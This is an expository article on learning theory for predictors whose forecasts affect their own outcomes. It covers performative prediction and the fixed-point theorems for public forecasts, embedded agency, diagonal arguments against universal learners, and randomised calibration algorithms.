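# Learning-theoretic models of agents that predict their own environment

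## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Learning theory is the mathematical study of what a procedure can learn from data, how quickly, and with what guarantees. Its standard models place the learner outside the process that produces the data. The usual example is weather forecasting, because a forecast does not affect whether it rains. But a central bank's inflation forecast affects inflation, because firms use it to set their prices. A navigation service likewise affects the traffic it predicts when its advice sends thousands of drivers down one road. In both cases, the predictor is part of the system it predicts.

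Social scientists argued for much of the twentieth century about forecasts that change their own outcomes, often calling them self-fulfilling or self-defeating prophecies. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) later gave machine learning a general framework for the problem and the name now in use. Prediction is performative when the forecast, or the model behind it, influences the outcome or the data later used to judge it. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I apologize" carries out an act instead of describing one. Two central questions are whether a forecast can still be correct after people have acted on it, and whether the correct forecast is also the one with the lowest loss.

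### Three channels of influence

A prediction can reach its own target through publication, through an action that it guides, or through another agent's model of the predictor.

In the classic case, publishing a forecast changes the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes drivers leaving a concert while an accident partly blocks the main road. The navigation system shows a small country road as the fastest way home, and enough drivers take it to congest it, which makes the forecast false.

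When a forecaster acts on a forecast, the forecast can change the outcome even if no one else sees it. A bank that estimates a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Some American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help, hoping the prediction will turn out wrong. The better the help works, the less accurate such a system will appear if it is scored only on recorded outcomes.

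The least visible way a forecast can change its target is through another agent's model of the predictor. Loan applicants who know or guess how the bank scores them can change their payment patterns before the bank has scored anyone. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider this harder to repair than the interest-rate effect. The bank could make its forecasts conditional on the rate it intends to charge, whereas strategic applicants undo the correlations that the model learned from past customers. This can happen even if the predictor publishes nothing and takes no action, as long as another agent can work out what it would predict. In the extreme case, the other agent runs a copy of the predictor.

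### The learner's round and its yardsticks

Most of the results use online learning, a setting with repeated rounds. In each round the learner issues a forecast p between 0 and 1, the outcome y follows (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), and the learner incurs a loss. With squared loss, (y − p)², a forecast of 0.7 for rain gives a loss of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) uses a version in which the environment chooses the outcome after the learner issues the forecast, so the outcome may depend on the forecast. The basic protocol therefore already allows forecasts to influence outcomes, and the difficulty is with the standards used to judge the learner.

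Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed alternative on the same sequence of data. Suppose a learner forecasts an event with probability 0.5 four times, and the event happens three times. Its total squared loss is 1.00. The best constant forecast, 0.75, would have had a loss of 0.75, so the regret is 0.25. Forecasts are calibrated if events given probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. For example, it rains on 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast.

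A Bayesian mixture is a weighted average of hypotheses whose weights change by Bayes' rule. If a learner gives equal weight to the hypotheses that an event's chance is 0.3 and that it is 0.8, it forecasts 0.55. If the event happens, the weights become 3/11 and 8/11, and the next forecast is about 0.66. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. In this example, it holds if the true chance is 0.8 but fails if the true chance is 0.6. It also fails if the chance changes with the forecast, because both hypotheses treat the chance as fixed.

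### Agents outside and inside their environment

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) distinguishes dualistic agents, which stand outside their environment and exchange only actions and observations with it, from embedded agents, which are part of the world they act on. It illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei, a dualistic agent, plays a video game. He sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He doesn't need to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy, an embedded agent, lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world and made of the same sort of parts, and her choice is one more fact about it.

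The best-developed theory of agents like Alexei is AIXI, an ideal agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI holds a Bayesian mixture of all computable environments, meaning those a computer program could simulate. A program of length ℓ gets prior weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count more, and AIXI picks the actions with the highest expected total reward under the mixture. Under some assumptions it does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI is not computable, so its hypotheses don't include any world that contains AIXI. Embedded agents also face a simpler obstacle, since a complete model of the world, including the agent, does not fit inside one part of that world.

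Ordinary learning theory assumes a dualistic agent for good reasons. To choose the best action, a learner needs a function from actions to results, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that Emmy, who is part of her world, has no such function. Regret compares a learner with its rivals on the same data, which is fair only if the rivals would have encountered the same data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces machine learning's use of the assumption to pattern recognition, where a prediction doesn't change the thing predicted, as when a handwritten 7 stays a 7 whatever a classifier predicts.

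Performative prediction lets the learner's output change the data, but it keeps the learner's computation outside the world and assumes that the world reacts the same way each time. Prediction is harder when the world contains that computation, because an environment that can compute a forecast can also produce an outcome that contradicts it, and so make any learner that commits to a definite number fail.

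### Whether a public forecast can be correct

Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, thought that economic forecasting could not succeed. In his 1928 habilitation thesis, he argued that any forecast published with authority would set off economic activity that changed the outcome. If the forecaster allowed for this reaction and published a new number, the public would react to that number too, and so on without end. He thought this problem distinguished predictions about society from predictions about nature.

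Two separate papers gave an answer in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where a forecast may draw voters to the leader (a bandwagon effect) or to the trailing candidate (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which forecasters keep to themselves and which therefore don't affect events, from public ones. They asked when a public prediction can come true even though it changes events.

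Let the response function g(p) be the probability of an event once the forecaster has announced p. A public forecast is correct if it is a fixed point, meaning that g(p) = p. For example, suppose a theatre sells out on Saturday with probability g(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, because talk of a sell-out brings in buyers. A forecast of 0.3 is wrong because announcing it raises the probability to 0.45. Solving p = 0.3 + 0.5p gives p = 0.6, which remains correct once announced.

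The general result requires only that g be continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a jump in the response. Simon and his contemporaries used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a topological result that also covers forecasts of many quantities together. For a single number, school calculus is enough. Let h(p) = g(p) − p. Since g(p) is a probability, h(0) = g(0) is at least 0 and h(1) = g(1) − 1 is at most 0. A continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below it must equal zero somewhere, and at that point g(p) = p. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present this as a drawing exercise in which nobody can draw the graph of g from the left side of the unit square to the right without touching the diagonal or lifting the pencil.

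The theorem holds whether or not the forecaster ever catches up with the public. In the theatre example, Morgenstern's regress runs 0.3, 0.45, 0.525, 0.5625 and approaches 0.6 without reaching it. The philosopher Roger Buck took the 1954 result to mean that a correct forecast is possible if such sequences converge. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called this a tempting mistake. If the response is g(p) = 1 − p, step-by-step adjustment from 0.2 alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever, yet a forecast of 0.5 is correct as soon as it is announced. Step-by-step adjustment still matters in practice, because a learner that does not know g may find a fixed point by repeated retraining.

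#### Responses that jump

Critics of the theorem have mostly objected to its assumption of continuity. Barrow (1998), in *In short*, a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, wrote that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". A citizen either votes or stays at home, and a count changes by whole votes. Barrow is right about exact fixed points, but the objection has less force against approximate ones. Suppose that each of N voters has a personal threshold at which the published vote share changes their mind, and that no two thresholds coincide. The response then moves in steps of 1/N, and some forecast comes within 1/N of the result it produces, a difference too small for any pollster to notice with a million voters.

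Abrupt changes in how people respond to a forecast can cause large forecast errors when many people share a threshold, or when one institution sets it. Perdomo observes that school counsellors often decide whom to help by a fixed cut-off in the predicted probability. Imagine a student who will drop out with probability 0.9 if left alone and 0.1 with intensive help, at a school that gives the help whenever the forecast of dropping out exceeds 0.5. Any forecast above 0.5 triggers the help and lowers the true probability to 0.1, while any other forecast leaves it at 0.9, so every possible forecast is wrong by at least 0.4.

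Perdomo's own example has a much smaller jump, with g(p) = p + 0.01 for forecasts up to one half and g(p) = p − 0.01 above it. Any definite forecast is off by one percentage point, so again no fixed point exists, but a forecaster who randomises can still match the outcomes on average.

How often responses jump is an empirical question, and opinions differ. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that for most self-defeating public predictions at least one correct prediction exists in principle. Polakow, Gebbie and Flint (2023), in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, report that the sociologist Richard Henshel concluded in 1995 that continuous reactions are so unrealistic in social life that the theorem rarely applies. They add that the 1954 papers showed only that a reaction *might* leave accuracy intact. John Muth's theory of rational expectations, published in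 1961 and still standard in economics, built on those papers and assumed that the reaction has no effect. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

#### What the forecaster has to know

*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, a reply to Simon, raises another objection. It accepts the mathematics of his proof but disputes its importance, arguing that the proof's real burden is "protosociological" and not mathematical. That seems right, because the proof takes only a few lines and the only contestable part is its premise that a population has one definite response to each announcement.

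Even where such a response exists, the forecaster has to know it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must also know how far the public will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief has its own correct forecast. If only half the theatre's public pays attention, so that g(p) = 0.3 + 0.25p, the correct forecast falls from 0.6 to 0.4. A forecaster who misjudges his credibility will publish the wrong number even though a correct one exists. The theorem answers Morgenstern's claim of impossibility but gives no method for finding the forecast.

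#### Several correct forecasts

There may also be more than one correct forecast. Palacio-Vera distinguishes hermits, who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from trackers, who do the same. If everyone is a hermit, like drivers avoiding a jam, g falls as p rises. A falling continuous curve crosses the diagonal exactly once, so there is only one correct forecast. If everyone is a tracker, like depositors in a bank run, g can rise steeply enough to cross the diagonal several times, and each crossing is a correct forecast.

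Let p be the announced probability that a bank will fail, and let g(p) = 0.1 + 0.8(3p² − 2p³) be the resulting probability that it does. The curve is S-shaped, with a slope of 1.2 in the middle and nearly flat ends, where depositors feel safe or have already fled. A forecast is correct when g(p) = p, which happens at about 0.15, at 0.5 and at about 0.85. Because all three forecasts are correct if announced, accuracy cannot determine which one the forecaster should choose, yet the choice changes the bank's chance of failing. Economists had the same difficulty when they applied Muth's idea to models with substantial dynamics, which no longer determined expectations uniquely. *The Origin and the Resolution of Nonuniqueness in Linear Rational Expectations* (2018) traces this history back to the fixed-point view of 1954.

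### The correct forecast and the best-scoring forecast

In the theatre example, the only correct forecast is 0.6, but a forecaster minimizing expected squared loss would announce 1.0. If the forecaster announces p, the theatre sells out with probability g(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The expected loss is g(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − g(p))p², which simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1p and so falls as the forecast rises. It is 0.24 at the correct forecast and reaches its minimum of 0.20 at a forecast of 1.0, although the theatre then sells out with probability only 0.8.

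Splitting the expected loss into two parts shows why. One is the variance of the outcome, g(1 − g), which no forecaster can avoid for a given g. The other is the squared error, (g − p)².

| Forecast p | Probability g(p) | Spread | Squared error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

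Moving the forecast from 0.6 to 1.0 adds 0.04 in error but removes 0.08 in spread, because the announcement makes the event more certain. Squared loss is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the true probability, provided their forecasts don't influence the outcome. That guarantee doesn't hold here because the forecast affects the event. The theatre's owner may welcome a forecast of 1.0, but a theatre-goer who trusts it overestimates the event's probability.

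Perdomo and colleagues supplied the general vocabulary. A model θ may be a single number, as here, or the millions of parameters of a neural network. The distribution map D(θ) is the rule that gives the data distribution that follows when someone deploys θ. In the theatre example, D(p) is a coin that lands on "sold out" with probability g(p). Performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

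PR(θ) = the expected loss of θ on data drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that its own deployment produced, with those data held fixed. On fixed data with frequency q, the forecast q minimizes squared loss, so a stable forecast must equal the frequency it produces, p = g(p). The stable forecast here is 0.6, and the optimal forecast is 1.0. The optimal forecast is not stable because announcing 1.0 leads to sell-outs on 80 percent of Saturdays, and a forecast of 0.8 would have a lower loss on those data.

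Hardt and Mendler-Dünner break the comparison into learning and steering. On the data that a forecast of 0.6 produces, changing the forecast to 1.0 would raise the loss from 0.24 to 0.40, so the change is a mistake as far as learning is concerned. But the change also steers the data, which lowers the loss by 0.20. The forecast of 1.0 therefore ends up with a loss of 0.20, less than the 0.24 for a forecast of 0.6.

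The gap between the correct forecast and the best-scoring one depends on how strongly the forecast acts on the world. With the weaker response g(p) = 0.54 + 0.1p, the correct forecast is again 0.6 and the best-scoring one is 0.6125. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example with a feature x, equal to 1 or −1, that shifts the chance of the event. The model forecasts ½ + θx and the true chance is ½ + μx + εθx, where μ is the feature's real effect and ε is the strength of the model's influence. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, a model without influence should use θ = 0.2, the stable model uses 0.25 and the optimal model uses about 0.33. As in the theatre example, a forecaster minimizes loss by exaggerating.

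Stable models can also be much worse than this, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stressed in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. In the bank example, all three correct forecasts are stable. The outer two each have an expected loss of 0.125, while the middle one has 0.25, the highest of any forecast the bank's analyst could publish. Step-by-step adjustment leads away from the middle forecast because the response there is steeper than the diagonal, so "stable" here does not imply that small disturbances die out.

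Calibration and regret both favour the forecast with the higher loss. A forecaster who announces 0.6 every Saturday is calibrated and has almost no regret, since 0.6 is also the best constant forecast for the outcomes that follow. One who announces 1.0 is miscalibrated and has a regret of about 0.04 per round against the constant 0.8, but has a lower average loss. Regret scores the constant 0.8 on the outcomes that followed the announcement of 1.0, although announcing 0.8 would have led to different outcomes.

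A forecaster can check whether a model is stable by collecting data under it, fitting the best model to those data, and seeing whether the new model does any better on them. No such check exists for optimality, because data collected under one model generally don't show how another would perform once deployed. The forecaster who announces 0.6 sees the theatre sell out on 60 percent of Saturdays, as he predicted. To discover that announcing 1.0 gives a lower loss, he would have to publish a number he knows to be wrong and observe how the public responds.

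## Why no learner can predict every environment

In the theatre and bank examples, the public always reacted to the published number in the same way. An environment could instead contain a copy of the forecaster's program, run it before each outcome, and produce whichever outcome the program gave the lower probability. Because such environments are possible, no computable method can learn every computable pattern. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published this argument in 1963 as an objection to Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic.

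### Putnam's diagonal argument

Carnap wanted a formula for the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam treated any such formula as the design of a learning machine, and he set two requirements for the machine. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2017) restates them for sequences of 0s and 1s. First, the machine must learn every computable pattern, meaning that if the data follow such a pattern, the probability it assigns to the correct next symbol must eventually rise above one half and stay there. Second, the machine must itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it.

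No machine meets both requirements. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence one symbol at a time by running the predictor on the symbols so far, starting with none. If it gives the symbol 1 a probability above one half, we add 0, and otherwise we add 1. Every step is a finite computation, so the sequence is computable. Yet the predictor never gives the next symbol a probability above one half, so it never learns the pattern. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that any list of infinite decimals omits a number that differs from the nth entry in its nth digit.

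Carnap replied that he would consider only laws of finite span, in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. He thought no physicist would take seriously a law like Putnam's example, which makes every prime-numbered position red. The reply is reasonable for physics, where the data do not depend on the physicist's method. It is weaker for a predictor whose rivals can model it, because doing the opposite of what the predictor expects is then an ordinary strategy.

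Putnam believed that scientists escape the diagonal argument by testing theories as people propose them, always using the earliest proposal that still fits the data. This procedure learns any computable pattern that someone eventually proposes. But Sterkenburg points out that the procedure is incomplete without a source of proposals, and if that source is a computable rule, the argument applies to the whole procedure.

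### Solomonoff's universal prior and its price

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, who took his problem from Carnap, described a learning machine meant to be at least as good as any other. One version is a Bayesian mixture over all computable probability distributions on sequences. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof of its main guarantee. Let μᵢ(x) be the probability that hypothesis i gives to the data x, and let w(i) be its prior weight. The mixture gives x the probability ξ(x), which is the sum of all the terms w(i)μᵢ(x) and therefore at least as large as any one of them. Taking logarithms,

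−log ξ(x) ≤ −log μᵢ(x) − log w(i).

Under logarithmic loss, a predictor that assigns probability q to the symbol that occurs loses −log₂ q bits. The inequality therefore limits the mixture's regret against hypothesis i to −log₂ w(i) bits on every sequence, however long. If the hypothesis is a 100-bit program with weight 2^(−100), the limit is 100 bits.

No computable mixture can have a guarantee this strong. If the mixture were computable, the sequence whose next symbol is always the one the mixture predicts is less likely would be computable too, and some program of length ℓ in the mixture would predict that sequence without loss. The mixture itself would lose at least one bit per round, because it never gives the actual symbol a probability above one half. After ℓ + 1 rounds, its regret would exceed the guaranteed limit of ℓ bits.

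Putnam's argument does not apply to Solomonoff's predictor because the predictor is not computable. Leonid Levin later made the idea rigorous by including every program in the mixture, even those that stop producing symbols at some point. A computer can list all programs, but it cannot list only those that never stop. The resulting probabilities may add up to less than one, and a computer can approximate them only from below, through rising lower bounds that converge on the true value. The mixture of all probability assignments of this kind can also be approximated from below, whereas the mixture of all computable distributions is not itself computable.

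The forecasts are harder to compute than these probabilities. A forecast is a ratio of two of them, and lower bounds on two numbers give no lower bound on their ratio. Sterkenburg uses a second diagonal sequence to prove that no program can compute rising lower bounds that converge to the forecasts. If one could, another program could use those bounds to build a sequence. It would output 1s until the lower bound for another 1 passed one half, which must happen because an endless run of 1s is a computable pattern. It would then output a 0, return to 1s until the bound passed one half again, and repeat this forever. The sequence would be computable, yet the predictor would favour a 1 just before each of infinitely many 0s. The forecasts are therefore only limit-computable, meaning that a program's successive guesses converge to them, but nobody can tell how far any guess is from the limit.

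Anyone who uses Solomonoff's predictor must stop the approximation at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and some computable sequence defeats it. The prior weights also depend on the programming language. Sterkenburg notes that any computable method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor under some choice of universal machine and time limits. He concludes that advice to approximate the ideal gives a designer almost no guidance.

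The regret bound is more useful because it holds for a mixture over any pool of predictors. Recent work such as *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) therefore aims to compete with a limited, computationally defined class of predictors on every binary sequence. A sequence that opposes such a mixture still makes it lose one bit per round. But by the regret bound, every predictor in the pool also loses nearly one bit per round in the long run, so none of them would have done much better.

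### How complex a general predictor must be

Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that a computable predictor must be complicated even if it only has to learn all *simple* sequences. He measures the complexity of a sequence or predictor by the length of the shortest program for it. A predictor may use unlimited time and memory, and it learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

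A program for the opposing sequence needs only the predictor's program and a few extra lines that run it and flip the answer. The sequence is therefore at most a constant number of bits, c, more complex than the predictor. Now suppose a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Since it fails on its opposing sequence, that sequence must have complexity above n, so the predictor's complexity must exceed n − c. The predictor needs this complexity to learn *all* of these sequences, but a trivial program can learn some very complex ones. For example, a program that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that begins with a long random string and continues with 0s forever.

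The bound is nearly exact. Legg describes a predictor of complexity about n that runs all programs of up to n bits and follows one that matches the data. The number of those programs that generate infinite sequences must be built into the predictor, and this takes about n bits.

Legg also proved that when n is above some limit, mathematicians cannot prove that any particular program learns all sequences up to complexity n. A program could search through every proof in a formal system for one that establishes this about some predictor, and then print the predictor. It would need only a fixed number of bits plus roughly log₂ n bits to specify n. If it succeeded, it would be a short description of a predictor that has no description much shorter than n bits. For large n this is a contradiction, so no such proof exists, although the predictors do. Legg estimates that the limit is on the order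 of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and machine. He infers that work on very general predictors must eventually become experimental. That follows for guarantees that cover every sequence up to a given complexity, but the theorem doesn't rule out proofs of weaker guarantees, such as a regret bound.

### Calibration fails too

A forecaster might aim only for calibration, which doesn't require knowing each outcome in advance. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule consistently must expect to be calibrated. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, replied that no prior guarantees calibration on every sequence. In his counterexample, it rains with probability g(p) after a forecast of p, and g(p) never equals p. Among days with the same forecast p, the frequency of rain therefore approaches g(p) instead of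 p.

*A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) gives the now usual form, in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the forecaster uses Laplace's rule of succession, which forecasts (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k ones in n rounds. The first ten rounds go as follows.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
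| Forecast | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The event never happened in the five rounds with a forecast of 0.50, and it happened every time in the other five, where the forecasts averaged 0.41. The overall averages obscure this pattern because the mean forecast of 0.46 is close to the event's frequency of 0.5. The total squared loss is 2.99, worse than the 2.50 from always forecasting 0.5.

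Noticing that the outcomes alternate doesn't help this forecaster. If he expects the pattern to continue and forecasts 0.1 for round 11, the rule produces a 1. The same holds for every deterministic method. The event happens whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and doesn't happen whenever it is 0.5 or more, so each forecast misses by at least 0.5. At least one of these two groups of rounds grows forever, and its average error stays at 0.5 or more, whereas calibration requires it to shrink towards zero.

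### When the prediction becomes part of the state

*Introspective Forecasting* (Michael, 2015) adds the prediction's influence to a standard model of learning from examples. The learner observes a state of the world and predicts a label, such as "pass" or "fail", for the next state. A rule called a recorder writes the prediction into the current state, and a fixed law of nature then produces the next state from the altered one. The prediction is correct if this next state has the predicted label.

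Michael's negative result holds as long as, in at least one state, the recorder leaves different traces for two labels, A and B, that are both possible outcomes. Suppose the world always starts in that state, and the law produces A if the trace of B is present and B otherwise. A prediction of A then leads to B, a prediction of B leads to A, and any other prediction leads to one of the two, so every predictor is wrong every time.

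His positive result covers laws that are less hostile. Suppose a school tells each pupil whether it expects them to pass. Of these pupils, 40 percent will pass whatever they hear, 20 percent will fail whatever they hear, 30 percent will do what was forecast and 10 percent will do the opposite. Only the last group has no correct forecast, so the highest possible accuracy is 90 percent. Michael proves that a learner can get arbitrarily close to this kind of maximum if it could learn the law of nature from ordinary pairs of earlier and later states.

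During training, the learner announces labels at random and observes what follows. It has to try different labels because a wrong forecast doesn't reveal the right one. For example, if a contrary pupil hears "pass" and fails, "fail" would also have been wrong, because the pupil would then have passed. Once the learner has a good model of how the outcome depends on the announced label, it uses the model to check each label and announces one that would come true. The training time must grow at least in proportion to the number of labels, unless the labels have some structure the learner can use.

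The guarantee depends on the law staying the same after training and on the learner seeing each resulting state in full. It is also limited by the share of states that have a correct forecast, which is zero in the hostile example.

### Wolpert's inference devices

All these arguments concern predictors that compute or learn. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), David Wolpert, then at NASA, assumed much less, only that a predicting device is part of the universe it answers questions about. His *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) gives the definitions in a simpler form.

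Let U be the set of possible histories of the universe. An inference device is a pair of functions on U. The setup function X(u) describes how someone has configured the device in history u, including the question they ask it, and the conclusion function Y(u) is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. Both answers must occur somewhere in U. Let Γ(u) be a fact about the universe with at least two possible values, such as whether the sky is cloudy at noon. The device infers Γ if, for each value γ, there is a setup such that the device correctly answers "Is Γ equal to γ?" in every history with that setup.

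No device can infer its own answer, because it would need a setup under which it answers yes exactly when its answer is no. Wolpert presents this as a refutation of Pierre-Simon Laplace's claim that a vast enough intellect could foresee the whole future. Adding more devices doesn't help, because the combination is also a device with its own answer.

Wolpert showed in his other theorem that two devices cannot infer each other if they can be set up independently, meaning that every combination of their setups occurs in some history. If they could, one setup of the first device would make its answer always match the second's, and one setup of the second would make its answer always the opposite of the first's. In a history with both setups, the two answers would have to be both the same and different, which is impossible.

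The proofs don't depend on chaos, quantum effects or limits on computation, and they hold even in a finite universe or for a device that answers after the event. From such weak assumptions, Wolpert shows only that each device has some question it can't always answer correctly. A device may still predict the weather, the planets and almost everything else that anyone cares about. The theorems concern guaranteed correctness, so they don't limit how often a device is right.

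### What the argument needs

An environment can defeat a chosen predictor by doing the opposite of what it forecasts only if the environment can read the forecast or compute it before the outcome occurs. Reading a published forecast and comparing it with 0.5 takes almost no computation. To compute an unpublished forecast, the environment needs the predictor's program, the same data and enough time.

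One of Legg's lemmas shows how much computation time matters. A single short program learns every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute once n is large enough. After seeing n symbols, it runs all programs of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts with one whose output matches those symbols. At n = 10 this can take about 4 million steps, while the environment has fewer than 2,048 to compute the eleventh symbol, so the environment cannot run the predictor in time to do the opposite. If the predictor publishes its forecasts, the environment no longer has to run it, and the predictor loses this advantage.

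Some sequences defeat forecasters even when the environment has no access to the forecaster. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, reports a theorem of Mark Schervish that there are uncountably many sequences on which no computable forecaster is calibrated. Belot adds that such sequences are typical in a topological sense. He imagines two players who take turns extending a record of outcomes, and shows that the one who wants the forecaster to be miscalibrated can always succeed. Yet a forecaster who always announces 0.5 is calibrated with probability 1 if the outcomes come from a fair coin, so "typical" here doesn't mean probable. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) comes closer to a practical threat. It gives a randomised algorithm that very probably generates a sequence containing a subsequence on which every forecasting algorithm in a broad class fails.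 But no computable sequence can defeat every computable forecaster, because the program that generates the sequence can also be used to predict it. A computable environment without random inputs therefore has to be matched to the forecaster it defeats.

A learner can be part of its environment without the environment having this access. A weather station belongs to the atmosphere it measures, but the rain doesn't depend on its forecasts, so the diagonal argument doesn't apply. The theatre's public reads the forecast, but its response has a fixed point at 0.6. The school that gives intensive help whenever the forecast of dropping out exceeds 0.5 fully meets the condition, although it only wants to help its students. Keeping a forecast secret doesn't prevent access if someone visibly acts on it, or if a rival has a copy of the program and its data. Game theorists meet a related difficulty when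 each player must predict opponents who are predicting that player. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) cites several impossibility results for that case.

A forecaster can also keep its forecast hidden from the environment by drawing it at random after the outcome is settled. The outcome can then depend on the probabilities of the possible forecasts, but not on the one actually drawn. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra used this kind of randomisation to make calibration possible on every sequence.

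## How randomised forecasts stay calibrated

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treated forecasting as a game against nature, meaning whatever determines the outcomes. Nature can prevent calibration if the forecaster must choose each forecast without randomising. A forecaster who may draw forecasts at random can bring the announced probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies on every sequence of outcomes.

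The outcome may depend on the probabilities used to draw the forecast and on all earlier forecasts and outcomes, but not on the number actually drawn. Theatre-goers who read the forecast before buying tickets break this condition, because their response depends on that number. The theorem therefore covers environments that model the forecaster or react to earlier forecasts, but not those that react to the current one.

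Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, reports that Foster and Vohra received many immediate rejections from journals saying that the result "cannot be true". Their technical report came out in 1991, and the paper was published in 1998.

### The minimax proof

Sergiu Hart, a game theorist, found a short proof in 1995 that randomised forecasts can stay calibrated. It starts with a forecaster who knows nature's strategy, but not the results of any coins that nature tosses. Each day the forecaster can work out the probability of rain and announce it, rounded to the nearest of N forecasts spaced 1/N apart. Rounding adds an error of at most 1/(2N). Chance adds another, because the frequency of rain on the days with a given forecast differs from its expected value. Over T days this second error averages at most ½√(N/T), which equals 1/(2N) when T = N³. The average gap between forecast and frequency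 is then at most 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough to bring it down to 0.1, and a million days to 0.01.

Forecasters don't know nature's strategy, but John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 makes that knowledge unnecessary. The theorem applies to games with finitely many strategies in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and forecasting on a grid for a fixed number of days is such a game. If a player can secure a certain result against any opposing strategy he knows in advance, then he also has a single randomised strategy that secures that result against all of them. Hart points out that it is usually a fallacy to conclude that one reply works against every strategy because each strategy has a reply, just as every child has a mother but no one is the mother of all children. The conclusion holds here only because the game is finite and the forecaster may randomise.

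The proof shows that a good strategy exists without constructing it, and a direct search is infeasible because the forecaster could mix too many deterministic rules. With eleven possible forecasts and ten days, there are 11^1023 of them, a number with more than a thousand digits (Foster and Vohra, *Calibration*, 2011). Later proofs supplied usable algorithms. The one in Foster's *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* randomises only between two neighbouring forecasts, p and p + ε, so the draw hides a difference of at most ε.

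### How small the error can be

The standard measure of calibration error adds up, over all forecast values, the gap between the number of events that occurred and the number the forecasts implied. If a forecaster announces 0.3 on 100 days and it rains on 25 of them, the forecasts implied 30 rainy days, so that value contributes 5 to the total. Hart's argument gives an average gap of order T^(−1/3) per day, so the total over T days is of order T^(2/3).

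A forecaster can do better than honest rounding by cancelling old errors. Suppose that, on the days when the forecast was 0.3, it rained five fewer times than forecast, and today's chance of rain is 0.6. If the forecaster announces 0.3 anyway, this shortfall shrinks by 0.3 on average, so about 17 such days remove it. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, analysed this process as a board game. One player points to an empty cell in a row. The other places a plus or a minus there, and may erase any minus signs to its left and any plus signs to its right. Each remaining sign represents an error the forecaster has not yet cancelled. The researchers found a strategy that leaves few enough signs to bring the calibration error below the order T^(2/3), a bound that had stood for more than two decades.

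An earlier result lowered the exponent in the T^(2/3) bound on calibration error by an unspecified positive amount. In July 2026, *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* gave an efficient algorithm with such a bound. In October, Dai and Fishelson (2026) gave the first explicit exponent, 0.662942288, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*.

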